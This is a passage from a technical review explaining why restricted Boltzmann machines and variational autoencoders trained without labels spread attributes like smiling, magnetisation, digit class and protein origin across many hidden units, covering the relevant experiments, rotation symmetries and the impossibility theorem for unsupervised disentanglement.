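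The formula holds once the sampling has run long enough that it no longer depends on its starting point, which may take very long. When someone flips a single unit, the other hidden units still have the values that went with the old label. They help determine the next image, which then determines their next values, so the old label can persist for many rounds. This probably explains why flipping the best-correlated unit in the magnet model did not reverse the magnetisation. A failed flip is therefore evidence only about the number of sampling rounds that were run, and a study should state that number.

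Even after a successful flip, one has to measure whether other attributes changed, and flip randomly chosen units for comparison to see how often the label changes anyway.

If changing a single unit doesn't work, one can fix a group of units at values typical of the desired class and enlarge the group until the label changes. The size of that group measures the spread for setting a label, just as k does for reading it. The two measures can be very different. If a hundred units each hold a copy of the label, one is enough to read it, but changing only that one has little effect because the other 99 still encode the old label. Fixing many units at once can also produce a combination that the model never generates itself, and the images may then stop looking like faces. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues checked for a similar problem with their digits by training separate RBMs on only zeros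 and only ones, and confirming that the altered digits had about the same log-likelihood under these models as real digits.

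## Restricted Boltzmann machines on faces, magnets, digits and proteins

Most of the evidence that ordinary RBMs spread labels across their hidden units comes from one study. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues chose one yes-or-no label for each of four very different datasets and trained RBMs on the data without the labels. They also trained RBMs with constraints on the weights, but the ordinary models show how RBMs represent the labels without those constraints.

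| Dataset | Examples | Visible layer | Label | Hidden units | Training updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 202,599 photographs | 64 × 64 pixels | smiling or not | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Ising magnets | up to 1,000,000 simulated grids | 64 × 64 spins (also 32 × 32) | sign of the magnetisation | 400 | 50,000 |
| MNIST digits | the zeros and ones among 70,000 images | 28 × 28 pixels | 0 or 1 | 400 | 50,000 |
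| KH protein domain | about 49,000 sequences | 62 positions × 21 symbols | bacterial or eukaryotic | 400 | 50,000 |

The hidden-layer sizes come from the paper's supplement. The main text gives 200 to 400 hidden units for the four models whose correlations it compares, and only later mentions 5,000 for the face model. The caption to the comparison refers readers to the supplement, so the face correlations probably come from the larger model too. The size of the magnet model is also uncertain, because a supplementary plot of the magnets' physical properties used 50 hidden units, with similar results for 10 and 100.

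### Faces

The CelebA photographs are in colour and show people in many poses against cluttered backgrounds. To turn them into black and white, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues averaged the three colour channels and compared the brightness of each pixel with a threshold that depends on its surroundings,

T = m · (1 + 0.05 · (s/R − 1))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness in a small window around the pixel, and R is the largest value of s in the image. Pixels brighter than T are on. On an evenly lit cheek, s is close to zero and T is about 0.95m, so a pixel stays on unless it is at least 5% darker than its surroundings. The dark edges around the eyes and mouth turn black. The model therefore has to learn about smiles mainly from the shape of the mouth, without colour or shading.

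The 500,000 updates used 100 images each, for a total of about 250 passes through the dataset. Some hidden units got stuck, either on or off for every image. A stuck unit adds the same pattern to every face, so its state contains no information about smiling or anything else. Every five passes, the researchers moved the contribution of any stuck units into the pixel biases and gave those units new small random weights so they could start learning again.

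They projected the trained model's images onto the label direction q(1) to confirm that the model generates both classes. Multiplying each pixel by the corresponding entry of q(1) and summing the results gives a number that tends to be higher for smiling faces. They did the same for a second label, whether the person wears glasses.

The paper reports an AUC above 0.9 for all four datasets, including the faces, but shows the underlying curves only for the digits and proteins. It plots the correlations between the units and smiling, but discusses the shapes of the histograms only for the proteins, magnets and digits. It also doesn't report any attempt to change a smile by flipping single units of the ordinary model, so the correlations are the only direct evidence that the smile is spread across many units.

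### Magnets

The Ising model is a standard model of magnetism in physics. Each site on a square grid has a spin, vᵢ, which points up (+1) or down (−1), and the energy of a configuration is

E(v) = − Σ vᵢvⱼ

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring sites. The opposite edges of the grid connect to each other, so every site has four neighbours. Configurations occur with a probability proportional to e^(−βE), where β is the inverse temperature. If all four neighbours of a spin point up, it also points up with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−8β)), which is 0.94 at β = 0.35 and 0.98 at β = 0.5. This small difference has a large effect on the whole grid. Below a critical value of about 0.44, up and down spins nearly balance. Above it, most spins in any one configuration point the same way, and up and down are equally likely to be the majority.

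The label is the sign of the magnetisation, meaning whether most spins are up or down. The researchers generated the training data by simulation at values of β from 0.35 to 0.5, combining moves that flip a single spin with moves that flip a whole cluster of aligned spins. Single flips alone would take a very long time to reverse the majority in a strongly magnetised grid, so the cluster moves help to represent both classes equally.

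For the magnets, the hidden units are also +1 or −1, and none of the units has a bias. The probability of a configuration is then

log P(v) = Σⱼ log cosh(Iⱼ(v)) + constant

Reversing all the spins changes the sign of every input Iⱼ, but cosh(x) = cosh(−x), so the model gives a configuration and its reversed copy the same probability. The balance between the two classes is therefore built into the model. The RBMs had to learn the rest of the physics, and they reproduced it well. The magnetisation and heat capacity of their samples matched those of the Ising model at each temperature, and the log-likelihood they gave to new configurations correlated with the Ising energy.

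Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues found that a number of hidden units correlated fairly strongly with the label. High correlations are easy to get in a magnet. By symmetry, the correlation of a single spin with the label, the sign of the magnetisation, equals the average of |Σvᵢ|/N, the size of the magnetisation per spin. On a large grid at β = 0.5 this is 0.91, so a single spin matches the label about 96% of the time. On a 64 by 64 grid of independent spins, the correlation would be 0.01.

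Hidden units can correlate strongly with the label just as easily, even with the random weights they have before training. These weights almost never add up to exactly zero, so a unit's input shifts one way when most spins point up and the other way when most point down. At β = 0.5 on a large grid, half of all units with random weights have a correlation above 0.83 with the label. A tail of high correlations in a model of strongly magnetised grids is therefore weak evidence that training concentrated the label in those units. The AUC is just as unsurprising, since the label is defined as the sign of a sum over the visible layer.

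### Flipping the best unit

The researchers nevertheless used the magnets to test whether a unit controls the label. They took an ordinary RBM trained on 64 by 64 grids at β = 0.443, just on the magnetised side of the transition, and found the three units whose inputs correlated best with the magnetisation. Changing the state of the best one during sampling did not change the sign of the magnetisation. The same change did flip the magnetisation in a model in which constraints had gathered the label into one unit, so the test can detect a unit that controls the label.

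It's worth asking why the flip failed, because Bayes' rule puts a limit on how long it can go on failing. Writing "up" for a grid with mostly up spins,

P(up | hⱼ = +1) = P(hⱼ = +1 | up) · P(up) / P(hⱼ = +1)

In this model P(up) and P(hⱼ = +1) are both one half, by symmetry, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. Fixing a unit's state therefore eventually determines the label as reliably as that state predicts it. For example, if a unit is at +1 in 90% of the grids that point up, holding it at +1 eventually produces grids that point up 90% of the time.

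Two explanations remain. The state of the best unit may follow the label only loosely. The researchers chose this unit by the correlation of its input, which can be high even if small weights leave the state almost random. Or, as in the previous section, the sampling may not have run long enough for the remaining units to lose the old sign. RBM sampling has no equivalent of the cluster moves that helped the simulation reverse a whole grid. The figure caption includes the temperature and grid size but not the number of sampling rounds, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

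In either case, nobody could use the unit to switch the label in practice. This is the study's most direct evidence that a spread label is hard to set, but it is narrow. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues conclude that changing the few most correlated units isn't enough to determine the label of generated data, but the experiment they show changes one unit in one dataset. They extrapolate from the correlations to groups of units and to the other datasets.

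### Digits

Researchers often test new methods on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Here the RBM learned only from images of the digits 0 and 1, with each pixel set to on or off by thresholding its brightness at 0.5.

The trained model generated good zeros and ones, but its sampling chains very rarely switched between the two digits. The images were 64 Gibbs rounds apart, so a chain kept producing the same digit for hundreds of rounds. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues suggest that zeros and ones are so different that no probable images lie between them. An RBM trained on all ten digits switches more often, because the other digits provide intermediate shapes.

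Gibbs sampling redraws both layers in every round, so the digit's identity can survive only if the hidden layer preserves it each time. With 400 units, many can change at random in any round without affecting the digit, so flipping one weakly related unit would probably do little in the digit model as well, though the researchers don't report trying it.

As with the magnets, some hidden units correlated more strongly with the label than the rest. A linear probe predicted the label almost perfectly, which fits the bound of almost 1 bit from the previous section. But a zero is easy to tell from a one even from the pixels, because a zero usually has an empty middle and a one doesn't. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the RBM made the label easier to read than it was in the image.

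Europhysics News (2025) shows the weights of a much smaller RBM, with only ten hidden units, trained on 6,000 images of the digits 3, 8 and 9. Each unit's weights form a pattern over the image, and the pixel biases form another. To generate an image, the model adds the patterns of the units that are on to the biases. The resulting digit depends on the whole combination of units that are on, and ten units allow at most 1,024 combinations.

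### Proteins

The fourth dataset consists of sequences of the KH domain, a section found in many proteins that bind RNA or single-stranded DNA. The sequences came from Pfam, a database of protein families. Each is labeled as coming from either bacteria or eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), a difference that, unlike a smile, a person couldn't see at a glance.

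Related proteins differ in length, so biologists first line them up, leaving gaps where a sequence lacks a part that others have. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues kept only the columns with fewer than 50% gaps, which left 62 positions. Each position holds one of 21 symbols, the 20 amino acids or a gap. The visible layer has one unit for each symbol at each position, 1,302 in total, and exactly one of the 21 units at each position is on. Databases contain many near-copies from closely related species, so the researchers also gave less weight to sequences that differed from many others at no more than 20% of positions.

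The trained model reproduced how often each amino acid occurs at each position. To test whether the sequences it generated would work as proteins, the researchers predicted their three-dimensional structures with AlphaFold and compared them with those of natural KH domains. The generated sequences scored above 0.7 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 means that two structures are significantly similar.

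A linear probe on the hidden layer distinguished bacterial from eukaryotic sequences with an AUC of about 0.9, although each hidden unit had only a low correlation with the label. These results are compatible because many weak units can predict the label well together. If the probe's output follows a bell curve of the same width in each class, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67 between the output and the label. By the formula for averaging weak units in the previous section, about 80 units with a correlation of 0.1 each would be enough to reach this, or about 330 with a correlation of 0.05, provided that their errors are independent, and the model had 400 units. The protein RBM is therefore the clearest case of a label spread thinly across many units.

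Some of the differences the probe uses may have little to do with how the proteins work. Bacterial sequences have more gaps, especially around positions 35 to 40, a segment that bacteria often lack. The amino acids also differ. For example, position 19 usually holds lysine in bacteria but not in eukaryotes, and position 49 holds glycine more consistently in eukaryotes. Since the alignment treats gaps the same way as amino acids, a probe could get some of its accuracy from sequence length alone. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues had reliable taxonomic labels for only about 10% of the sequences. This doesn't affect the training of an ordinary RBM, which uses no labels, but it limits the data available for measuring correlations and training probes.

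### One label per dataset

The four cases show that an RBM can learn data with two clear classes, and keep the class readable from its hidden units, without having a separate unit for the class. The datasets differ too much for this to be a peculiarity of images. Even one clear case would show that unlabelled training doesn't always produce a unit for each obvious class.

It is harder to say how common the pattern is. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues write that RBMs generically learn entangled representations, but whether a representation is entangled depends on the label. CelebA has 40 attributes, so a model with 5,000 hidden units has 200,000 correlations between units and attributes, and the histogram for smiling covers 5,000 of them. Another attribute could have a unit of its own without contradicting anything in the study. Finding out would require computing the correlations for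 all 40 attributes and counting how many attributes have a unit whose correlation is far from the rest. This would take little extra work once the model is trained.

The labels are also all easy. Each has two values, and in the digits and the magnetised grids, the classes are far apart in the raw data. A rare or faint label might behave differently. For example, the model might not learn it at all, and then the probe would fail too.

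The study uses only one kind of model, with two-valued hidden units, and essentially one set of training choices for each dataset. Such choices are known to affect what the hidden units represent. *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson, 2019) used simplified model proteins to examine how the features an RBM learns change with its defining parameters. A histogram from a model with 400 units might therefore look different with 50 or 5,000, even for the same data and label, and comparing the four datasets can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of model size.

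### Music

Starting from the hidden units and asking what they represent avoids having to choose a label in advance. Kobayashi and Watanabe did this with an RBM trained on Bach's keyboard music. They wanted to know whether it would have units for parts of music such as chords or short phrases, since earlier work had found that hidden units of RBMs trained on digits often look like fragments of pen strokes.

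The training data came from 56 files of Bach's works, cut into overlapping windows of two measures. Each window became a grid of 72 pitches by 192 time steps, or 13,824 pixels, with a pixel on where a note sounds. Each window appeared at its original pitch and in 11 transpositions, which gave 21,444 images in all. The model had 2,048 hidden units.

For each hidden unit j, they calculated how much switching it on changes the probability of each pixel when all the other units are off,

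σ(bᵢ + wᵢⱼ) − σ(bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the bias of the pixel and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This produced the local textures described in the first section, mostly about as long as a sixteenth note, with no recognisable chords in any of the 2,048 patterns.

Switching on one unit at a time is simple, but in the model many units are on at once. Suppose a pixel has a bias of −3.9 and a unit's weight on it is 2. With the other units off, the unit raises the probability of a note from 0.02 to 0.13. If the other units together add 3 to the pixel's total input, the same unit raises it from 0.29 to 0.75. A unit might therefore complete a chord that other units have begun, which would be hard to recognise from its pattern alone.

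One generated sample contained several chords, including an E major triad followed by a B major triad, although no single unit's pattern contained a recognisable chord. Kobayashi and Watanabe take this to mean that groups of units may encode chords together. They generated the sample with a rule that starts with an empty grid and at each step keeps only the most probable pixels, one more than in the previous step. Ordinary Gibbs sampling produced only noise after 1,000 rounds from random pixels and a few sparse lines from an empty grid. The rule contains no music theory, so the chords must come from the weights, but they don't show that the model's own distribution contains well-formed chords. A probe trained to name the chord or key from all 2,048 units would be a more direct test, but the study didn't include one.

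Kobayashi and Watanabe also tested whether a piece and its transposition, which sound similar to a listener, have similar hidden states. They shifted two pieces from the training data by a semitone each and compared the hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for states with no active units in common. The average similarity between a piece and its own shifted version was 0.23 for one piece and 0.22 for the other. It was higher, about 0.25, between one piece and the shifted version of the other. The original grids showed the same order, because a shifted piece shares few pixels with its unshifted version and happened to share more with the other piece. Similarity in the hidden layer mostly depended on which notes the windows had in common. It did not clearly reflect whether two windows came from the same piece in different keys, which is a simple label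 for a musician.

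## Why training does not assign a label to one unit

The lack of labels during training doesn't by itself explain why the RBMs in the previous section spread the labels across many units. The difference between a zero and a one is about the largest in its dataset, and the model could have learnt a separate unit for it without labels. Training does little to favour such a unit, because the likelihood depends on the hidden units only through P(v), the probability of each image. Two models that give every image the same probability have the same likelihood, even if one represents the smile in a single unit and the other in 400.

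### An exact tie

For one type of hidden unit, it is easy to prove that such pairs of models always exist. A Gaussian hidden unit can take any real value, and the energy contains a term hⱼ²/2 that keeps it from growing too large:

E(v, h) = − Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ + ½ Σⱼ hⱼ² − Σⱼ Iⱼ(v)hⱼ

With the image fixed, each hidden unit follows a bell curve centred on its input. Summing over the hidden layer now means integrating e^(−h²/2 + Ih) over all values of h, which gives e^(I²/2) times a constant. The probability of an image is therefore

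P(v) = constant · e^(Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ + ½ Σⱼ Iⱼ(v)²)

Each input is a weighted sum of pixels, so one can write the sum of the squared inputs as

Σⱼ Iⱼ(v)² = Σᵢ Σₖ vᵢvₖ (Σⱼ wᵢⱼwₖⱼ) = vᵀWWᵀv

where W is the table of all the weights, with one row per pixel and one column per hidden unit. The weights affect P(v) only through WWᵀ. Decelle and Furtlehner (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*, derive this for real-valued and for binary visible units. In the binary case the result is the Hopfield model, a classic model of memory in which the visible units interact directly in pairs.

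Now let R be any rotation of the hidden layer, meaning a square matrix with RRᵀ equal to the identity, and replace W with WR. Then

(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

and every image has exactly the same probability as before. This is the rotation of the two-unit example in the first section, applied to a whole layer.

Rotating a layer can spread a label from one unit across all of them. Suppose that a layer of 400 Gaussian units has uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and that the first unit's input is exactly the label. The first unit then has a correlation of 1 with the label, and the other 399 have a correlation of 0. There is a rotation matrix for 400 units whose entries are all 0.05 or −0.05. Applying it gives every unit a correlation of 0.05 or −0.05 with the label. A linear probe still predicts the label perfectly, because a weighted sum of the new inputs gives back the old ones. The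 likelihood is the same for both arrangements, although the first is the most disentangled possible and the second is the most spread out.

Gradient ascent doesn't break the tie. In the Gaussian case, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to W is the difference between the data's and the model's pixel correlations, multiplied by W. The model's correlations depend only on WWᵀ, so rotating the starting weights rotates the weights by the same R at every later step. If the starting weights are independent draws from one bell curve, as is common, they have no preferred direction, and all rotations of the final layer are equally likely. In the example with 400 units, the best unit would then typically have a correlation of about 0.16 with the label. A penalty on the squared weights makes no difference either, since the sum of all squared weights is the sum of the diagonal entries of WWᵀ.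 (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, don't treat all rotations exactly alike.)

### What binary units change

The models in the previous section had binary hidden units, for which the tie isn't exact. In the magnet model, the hidden layer adds Σⱼ log cosh(Iⱼ) to log P(v). For small inputs,

log cosh(I) = I²/2 − I⁴/12 + …

A rotation preserves the sum of the squares but not the sum of the fourth powers. The table shows the effect on an image whose squared inputs add up to 16, when different numbers of units share the input equally.

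| Units that share the input | Input to each unit | Hidden layer's contribution to log P(v) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.30 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 7.80 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 7.95 |
| any number of Gaussian units | any | 8 |

With 400 units instead of one, the image is about 100 times as probable relative to an image with zero input. The two arrangements now give different distributions, and the data may fit one of them better. Which one fits better depends on how fast the probability should rise along a pattern of pixels, not on whether the pattern is a label that people care about.

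The values in the lower rows of the table are also close to one another and to the Gaussian value. Many binary units with small inputs act together almost like Gaussian units, so going from 100 units to 400 changes the image's relative probability by only about 16%. With binary units, the relative probability therefore depends on whether a label is in one unit or spread across many, but hardly on how it is spread. Early in training, when all the weights are small, it hardly depends on either, because an input of 0.2 to one unit and inputs of 0.14 to two units contribute the same amount to within 0.0001.

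### How patterns grow in the weights

Since the tie is nearly exact at the start, the next step is to work out what arrangement training actually produces. One can write any table of weights as a sum of simple pieces called singular modes:

wᵢⱼ = Σₐ λₐ · xₐ(i) · yₐ(j)

Each mode a has a strength λₐ, a visible-side vector xₐ with one entry per pixel, and a hidden-side vector yₐ with one entry per hidden unit. The visible-side vector is a pattern in the image, and the hidden-side vector lists how much each hidden unit responds to that pattern. All the vectors have length 1, and on each side the vectors of different modes are perpendicular.

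For an RBM in which both layers are Gaussian, Decelle and Furtlehner solve the learning process exactly. If the visible and hidden units each have a built-in variance of 1, the strength of a mode changes as

dλ/dt = λ · (D − 1/(1 − λ²))

where D is the variance of the data along the mode's pattern. A small mode grows if D is above 1 and shrinks to zero if it is below. Growth stops when λ² = (D − 1)/D, where the model's variance along the pattern equals the data's. A pattern with D = 4 ends at λ = 0.87 and one with D = 1.2 at λ = 0.41. The first also grows 15 times as fast at the beginning, so the model learns the patterns roughly in order of their variance.

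Meanwhile, the visible-side vectors rotate until they match the principal components of the data, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, second most, and so on. How fast two vectors rotate depends on the difference between the variances of the two components they mix. If the variances are equal, the vectors do not rotate. So if smiling and lighting accounted for the same amount of variance, a mode could remain a blend of the two throughout training, even on the visible side.

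Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2017), in *Spectral Dynamics of Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, showed that an RBM with binary units follows the same equations early in training. They checked this on MNIST with a model of 400 hidden units. After one pass through the images, the ten strongest modes matched the leading principal components of the data. After ten passes, these modes had visibly changed because modes were interacting with each other. Under the simple theory, roughly the first 50 modes would grow and the rest would shrink, but after long training the boundary was at around the 250th mode.

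None of this determines the hidden-side vectors, which control how a label is spread across units. Early in training, each step multiplies the weights along a principal component by the same factor for every hidden unit, so it amplifies each unit's initial response to that component. If the initial weights are independent and random, so are these responses, and the mode's hidden-side vector has random entries of comparable size across the layer.

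### From modes to labels

The papers on learning dynamics don't discuss labels in the hidden layer, but the step to them is short. By the formulas in the second section, the covariance between a label and a unit's input is p(1 − p) times the unit's weighted sum applied to the label direction q(1), where p is the share of examples with the label. Inserting the modes gives

cov(u, Iⱼ) = p(1 − p) · Σₐ λₐ · yₐ(j) · (xₐ · q(1))

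where xₐ · q(1) measures how far the label direction lies along the pattern of mode a. If it lies entirely along one mode, it is perpendicular to all the others, and only one term remains:

cov(u, Iⱼ) = p(1 − p) · |q(1)| · λ₁ · y₁(j)

Here |q(1)| is the length of the label direction. Only the last factor differs between units, so each unit's covariance with the label is proportional to its entry in that mode's hidden-side vector.

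The magnets come closest to this case. By symmetry, the average "up" grid minus the average "down" grid has the same value at every site, and magnetised grids also vary most along this uniform pattern. Something similar may hold for the zeros and ones. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*, argue that when the data form a few well-separated clusters, the modes that develop point towards the clusters' averages. With two clusters, the main pattern is then the difference between their averages, once the biases account for what the clusters share.

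Converting covariances to the correlations in a histogram requires dividing by the standard deviation of each unit's input, which depends on all the modes. If the label's mode dominates, every input is nearly a multiple of the same quantity, and all units with a non-negligible entry correlate strongly with the label. If the label's mode is one of many, the same hidden-side vector gives low correlations for all units. This could explain why the magnet model had a tail of high correlations and the protein model had none, although the label may be equally spread in both.

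How widely a label is spread across units depends on how the entries of the hidden-side vector are distributed. The kurtosis is one measure of this. It is the average fourth power of the entries divided by the square of their average square. The relative kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a bell curve. If the entries average to about zero, the number of units divided by the kurtosis is the effective number of units that share the mode. The table applies this to a layer of 400 units.

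| Entries of the hidden-side vector | Relative kurtosis | Effective number of units | Typical largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| one entry of 1, the rest 0 | 397 | 1 | 1 |
| random, from a Laplace distribution (sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve) | 3 | 67 | 0.22 |
| random, from a bell curve | 0 | 133 | 0.16 |
| all of equal size | −2 | 400 | 0.05 |

In the 2018 paper, Decelle and colleagues measured the relative kurtosis in trained models and found no stable pattern. In some runs it fluctuated around zero. In others, including the MNIST model, it rose to a value between 0 and 3 in either the visible-side or the hidden-side vectors. The MNIST model had 100 hidden units, so each of its strongest modes was spread over the equivalent of at least about 17 units. A mode confined to one unit would have had a relative kurtosis of nearly 100. Training can therefore concentrate the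 modes somewhat, but in these experiments it never came close to confining one to a single unit.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one group and small models, and the experiments didn't check whether any digit class lay along a single mode. The theory also doesn't predict the shape of the hidden-side vectors. Decelle and colleagues assume that the shape stays the same throughout training, partly because they don't know what makes it change. They note that a positive relative kurtosis favours states that combine several modes in one image.

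Most labels probably don't lie along one mode. In photographs of faces, hair, lighting and background are likely to account for more variance than the mouth, so the smile direction would overlap with many modes. Each unit's covariance with smiling is then a sum of entries from several hidden-side vectors. If these entries are unrelated, the distribution of the sums tends towards a bell curve, the more spread-out of the two random shapes in the table.

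### The impossibility theorem

Variational autoencoders raise the same problem in a more general form. Training a VAE maximises

E[log P(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ P(z))

where x is an image, z the list of hidden variables, and q(z | x) the distribution that the encoder gives for that image. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it penalises encodings that stray from the fixed prior P(z). The prior is usually a standard normal distribution, which looks the same in every direction. If one rotates the hidden variables and builds the reverse rotation into the decoder, the model generates exactly the same images.

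Using a prior that isn't round doesn't avoid this problem. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent continuous factors z, there are infinitely many ways to convert them into new factors f(z) that have exactly the same distribution, although every new factor depends on every old one.

The proof constructs f as follows. Suppose two independent factors, smile intensity and light position, are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. First, f converts each number into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.5 becomes 0. The pair now has a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, which rotation does not change. Next, f rotates the pair using the sum-and-difference code (a, b) from the first section, then converts the results back to numbers between 0 and 1. A face with smile 0.9 and light 0.5 becomes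 (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the light, to 0.9, changes both numbers, giving (0.97, 0.50). Yet across all faces the new numbers are also independent and uniform. For factors with other distributions, f has an extra step at each end to convert them to uniform ones and back.

If one process generates images from z and another generates the same images from f(z), the images have the same distribution in both cases. A method trained only on images must therefore learn the same representation from either process. If that representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z).

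The theorem requires factors with a continuous density, so it doesn't directly cover yes-or-no labels, but a similar construction works for them. If u and s are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then s and the product us are also independent, with the same probabilities. The product is +1 when u and s agree.

Locatello and colleagues relate their result to older work on recovering independent sources from mixtures. In 1994 Comon showed that this is possible for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, and in 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that it generally isn't for nonlinear ones. The Gaussian RBM has linear inputs but still fails, because Comon's result doesn't cover a Gaussian layer.

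The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it doesn't show that unsupervised disentanglement is always impossible. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, it doesn't account for the structure that real data may have. Some models may naturally learn z rather than f(z). If they do, the theorem implies that the reason is the model's design and the data's structure, not the fit to the data alone.

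### Twelve thousand autoencoders

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether VAEs designed for disentanglement find such solutions in practice. They compared six methods that each modify the standard objective. The β-VAE multiplies the divergence term by a number β, and AnnealedVAE gradually relaxes a limit on how much the hidden layer can store. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, which measures the dependence between hidden units and is zero when they are independent. Two versions of DIP-VAE push the units towards being uncorrelated with equal variances.

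All the models had the same network architecture and ten hidden variables. The researchers trained each method at six strengths of its added term, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The datasets contain pictures of simple shapes, cars, toys and rooms whose true factors, such as position, size and colour, are known. The researchers scored every model with six disentanglement metrics.

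The method explained on average only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Runs with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a bad seed and a good setting. One would expect this if the objective leaves the arrangement of the hidden layer largely open, although some of the metrics may also reflect how much information the hidden layer contains.

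It was also hard to recognise the good models without labels. The researchers found that reconstruction error, the value of the objective and other quantities that don't need labels did not reliably track the disentanglement scores. Carrying over settings from a labelled dataset didn't work well either. The settings that scored best did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the metric changed as well.

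As intended, the total correlation of the sampled hidden variables generally fell as the penalty increased. In the encoder's means, which serve as the representation, it generally rose, except in the DIP-VAE version that penalises correlations in the mean directly. Even perfect independence wouldn't have been enough, because a penalty on dependence between units can't distinguish z from the theorem's factors f(z), which are equally independent.

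It is less clear whether this matters for users. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable link between higher disentanglement scores and needing fewer examples to learn a later task. They caution that a link could appear with models that disentangle more reliably. Their datasets are also much simpler than photographs of faces.

### Design choices that favour single units

The theorem does not rule out model features that distinguish between rotations, and the standard VAE already has one. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each hidden variable, but no correlations between the variables. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) treats this as a limitation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, argue that it is the reason VAEs disentangle as well as they do. In their analysis, the missing correlations and the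 encoder's random noise together force the decoder to be locally orthogonal, meaning that small changes to different hidden variables change the image in perpendicular directions. This closely resembles how principal component analysis finds its directions.

The VAE's objective equals log P(x) minus a gap, which is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of z given the image. Rotating the code can change the gap but not log P(x). Suppose the decoder is linear and, given an image, smile and light are independent, with precisions (one divided by the variance) of 9 and 3 in the exact distribution. An encoder without correlations can match this distribution, so the gap is zero. In the sum-and-difference code, the exact distribution has a precision of 6 for both units and an off-diagonal entry of 3, which the encoder can't represent. The smallest possible gap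 is then ½ ln(36/27), or about 0.14 per image, so the VAE's objective favours the code with one factor per unit.

This preference disappears if the two precisions are equal, because the rotated distribution then has no correlations either, and it would also disappear if the encoder could represent correlations. The favoured directions are those in which the decoder's effects on the image are perpendicular and differ in strength. These directions may or may not correspond to labels. A smile that tends to come with raised cheeks and narrowed eyes is one direction of this kind only if nothing else changes the same pixels.

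Biological neurons can't fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) shows in theory and in experiments that together these constraints lead single neurons to respond to single factors. The four faces in the first section illustrate why. With u and s in one unit each, the values are +1 and −1, and adding 1 to each unit makes them 0 and 2. The sum of the squared values, a simple measure of energy, then averages 4 across the faces. In the rotated code, the values go down to −1.41, so each unit needs a shift of 1.41 to avoid negative values, and the energy rises to 6. Mixed units use more energy because combining two factors gives more extreme values, which need a larger shift.

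Binary hidden units in an RBM, with states 0 and 1, can't be negative either, but the argument doesn't apply because the RBM's log-likelihood includes no penalty for units that are on. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights would also distinguish between rotations. Splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of about 0.71 leaves the sum of squares unchanged but raises the sum of absolute values to about 1.41. This penalty favours a few large weights over many small ones, but the large weights need not correspond to a label.

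The most direct way to make training favour a label is to use some labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four of the same datasets, with 100 or 1,000 labelled images each. A hundred labels cover 0.01% to 0.5% of the images, depending on the dataset. In one part of the study, they trained the models without labels and used the labels only to pick the best model from each group of 36 with different settings and seeds. The metrics MIG and DCI, calculated from 100 labelled images, were enough to identify good models. SAP was less reliable with so few images because it trains a classifier for each factor, and one factor in the cars dataset has 183 possible values.

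Selection still worked when the researchers grouped each factor's values into at most five bins, replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, or labelled only two of the factors, though labelling only two factors weakened it the most. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. Adding the labels to the training objective worked better than using them only for selection, even with just 100 labels.

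The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the labels supply the information that the images lack. However, these VAEs had ten hidden variables, and their training images were generated from a few known, independent factors. A model with 5,000 binary units, trained on photographs in which smiling is correlated with age, pose and lighting, may be much less likely to develop a smile unit that could be identified from the labels, even across 36 training runs.

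## Labels built from many features, and units shared between features

A label can also be spread across several units for reasons other than the near-tie in the likelihood. Some labels depend on many separate parts of the data. Two attributes may share a unit because they usually occur together, and unrelated features may share one because the model stores more features than it has units.

### A label decided by majority

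Consider an image with n independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label u be the sign of their sum S. An odd n avoids ties. By symmetry, every feature has the same correlation with the label, and the n correlations add up to the average of u·S, which is the average size of S. For large n, S follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √n, and its average size is √(2n/π). Dividing by n gives the correlation of each feature with the label:

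ρ ≈ √(2/(πn))

The table uses exact values, which differ from the formula only when n is small.

| Features in the sum | Correlation of each with the label | Right guesses from one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 75% |
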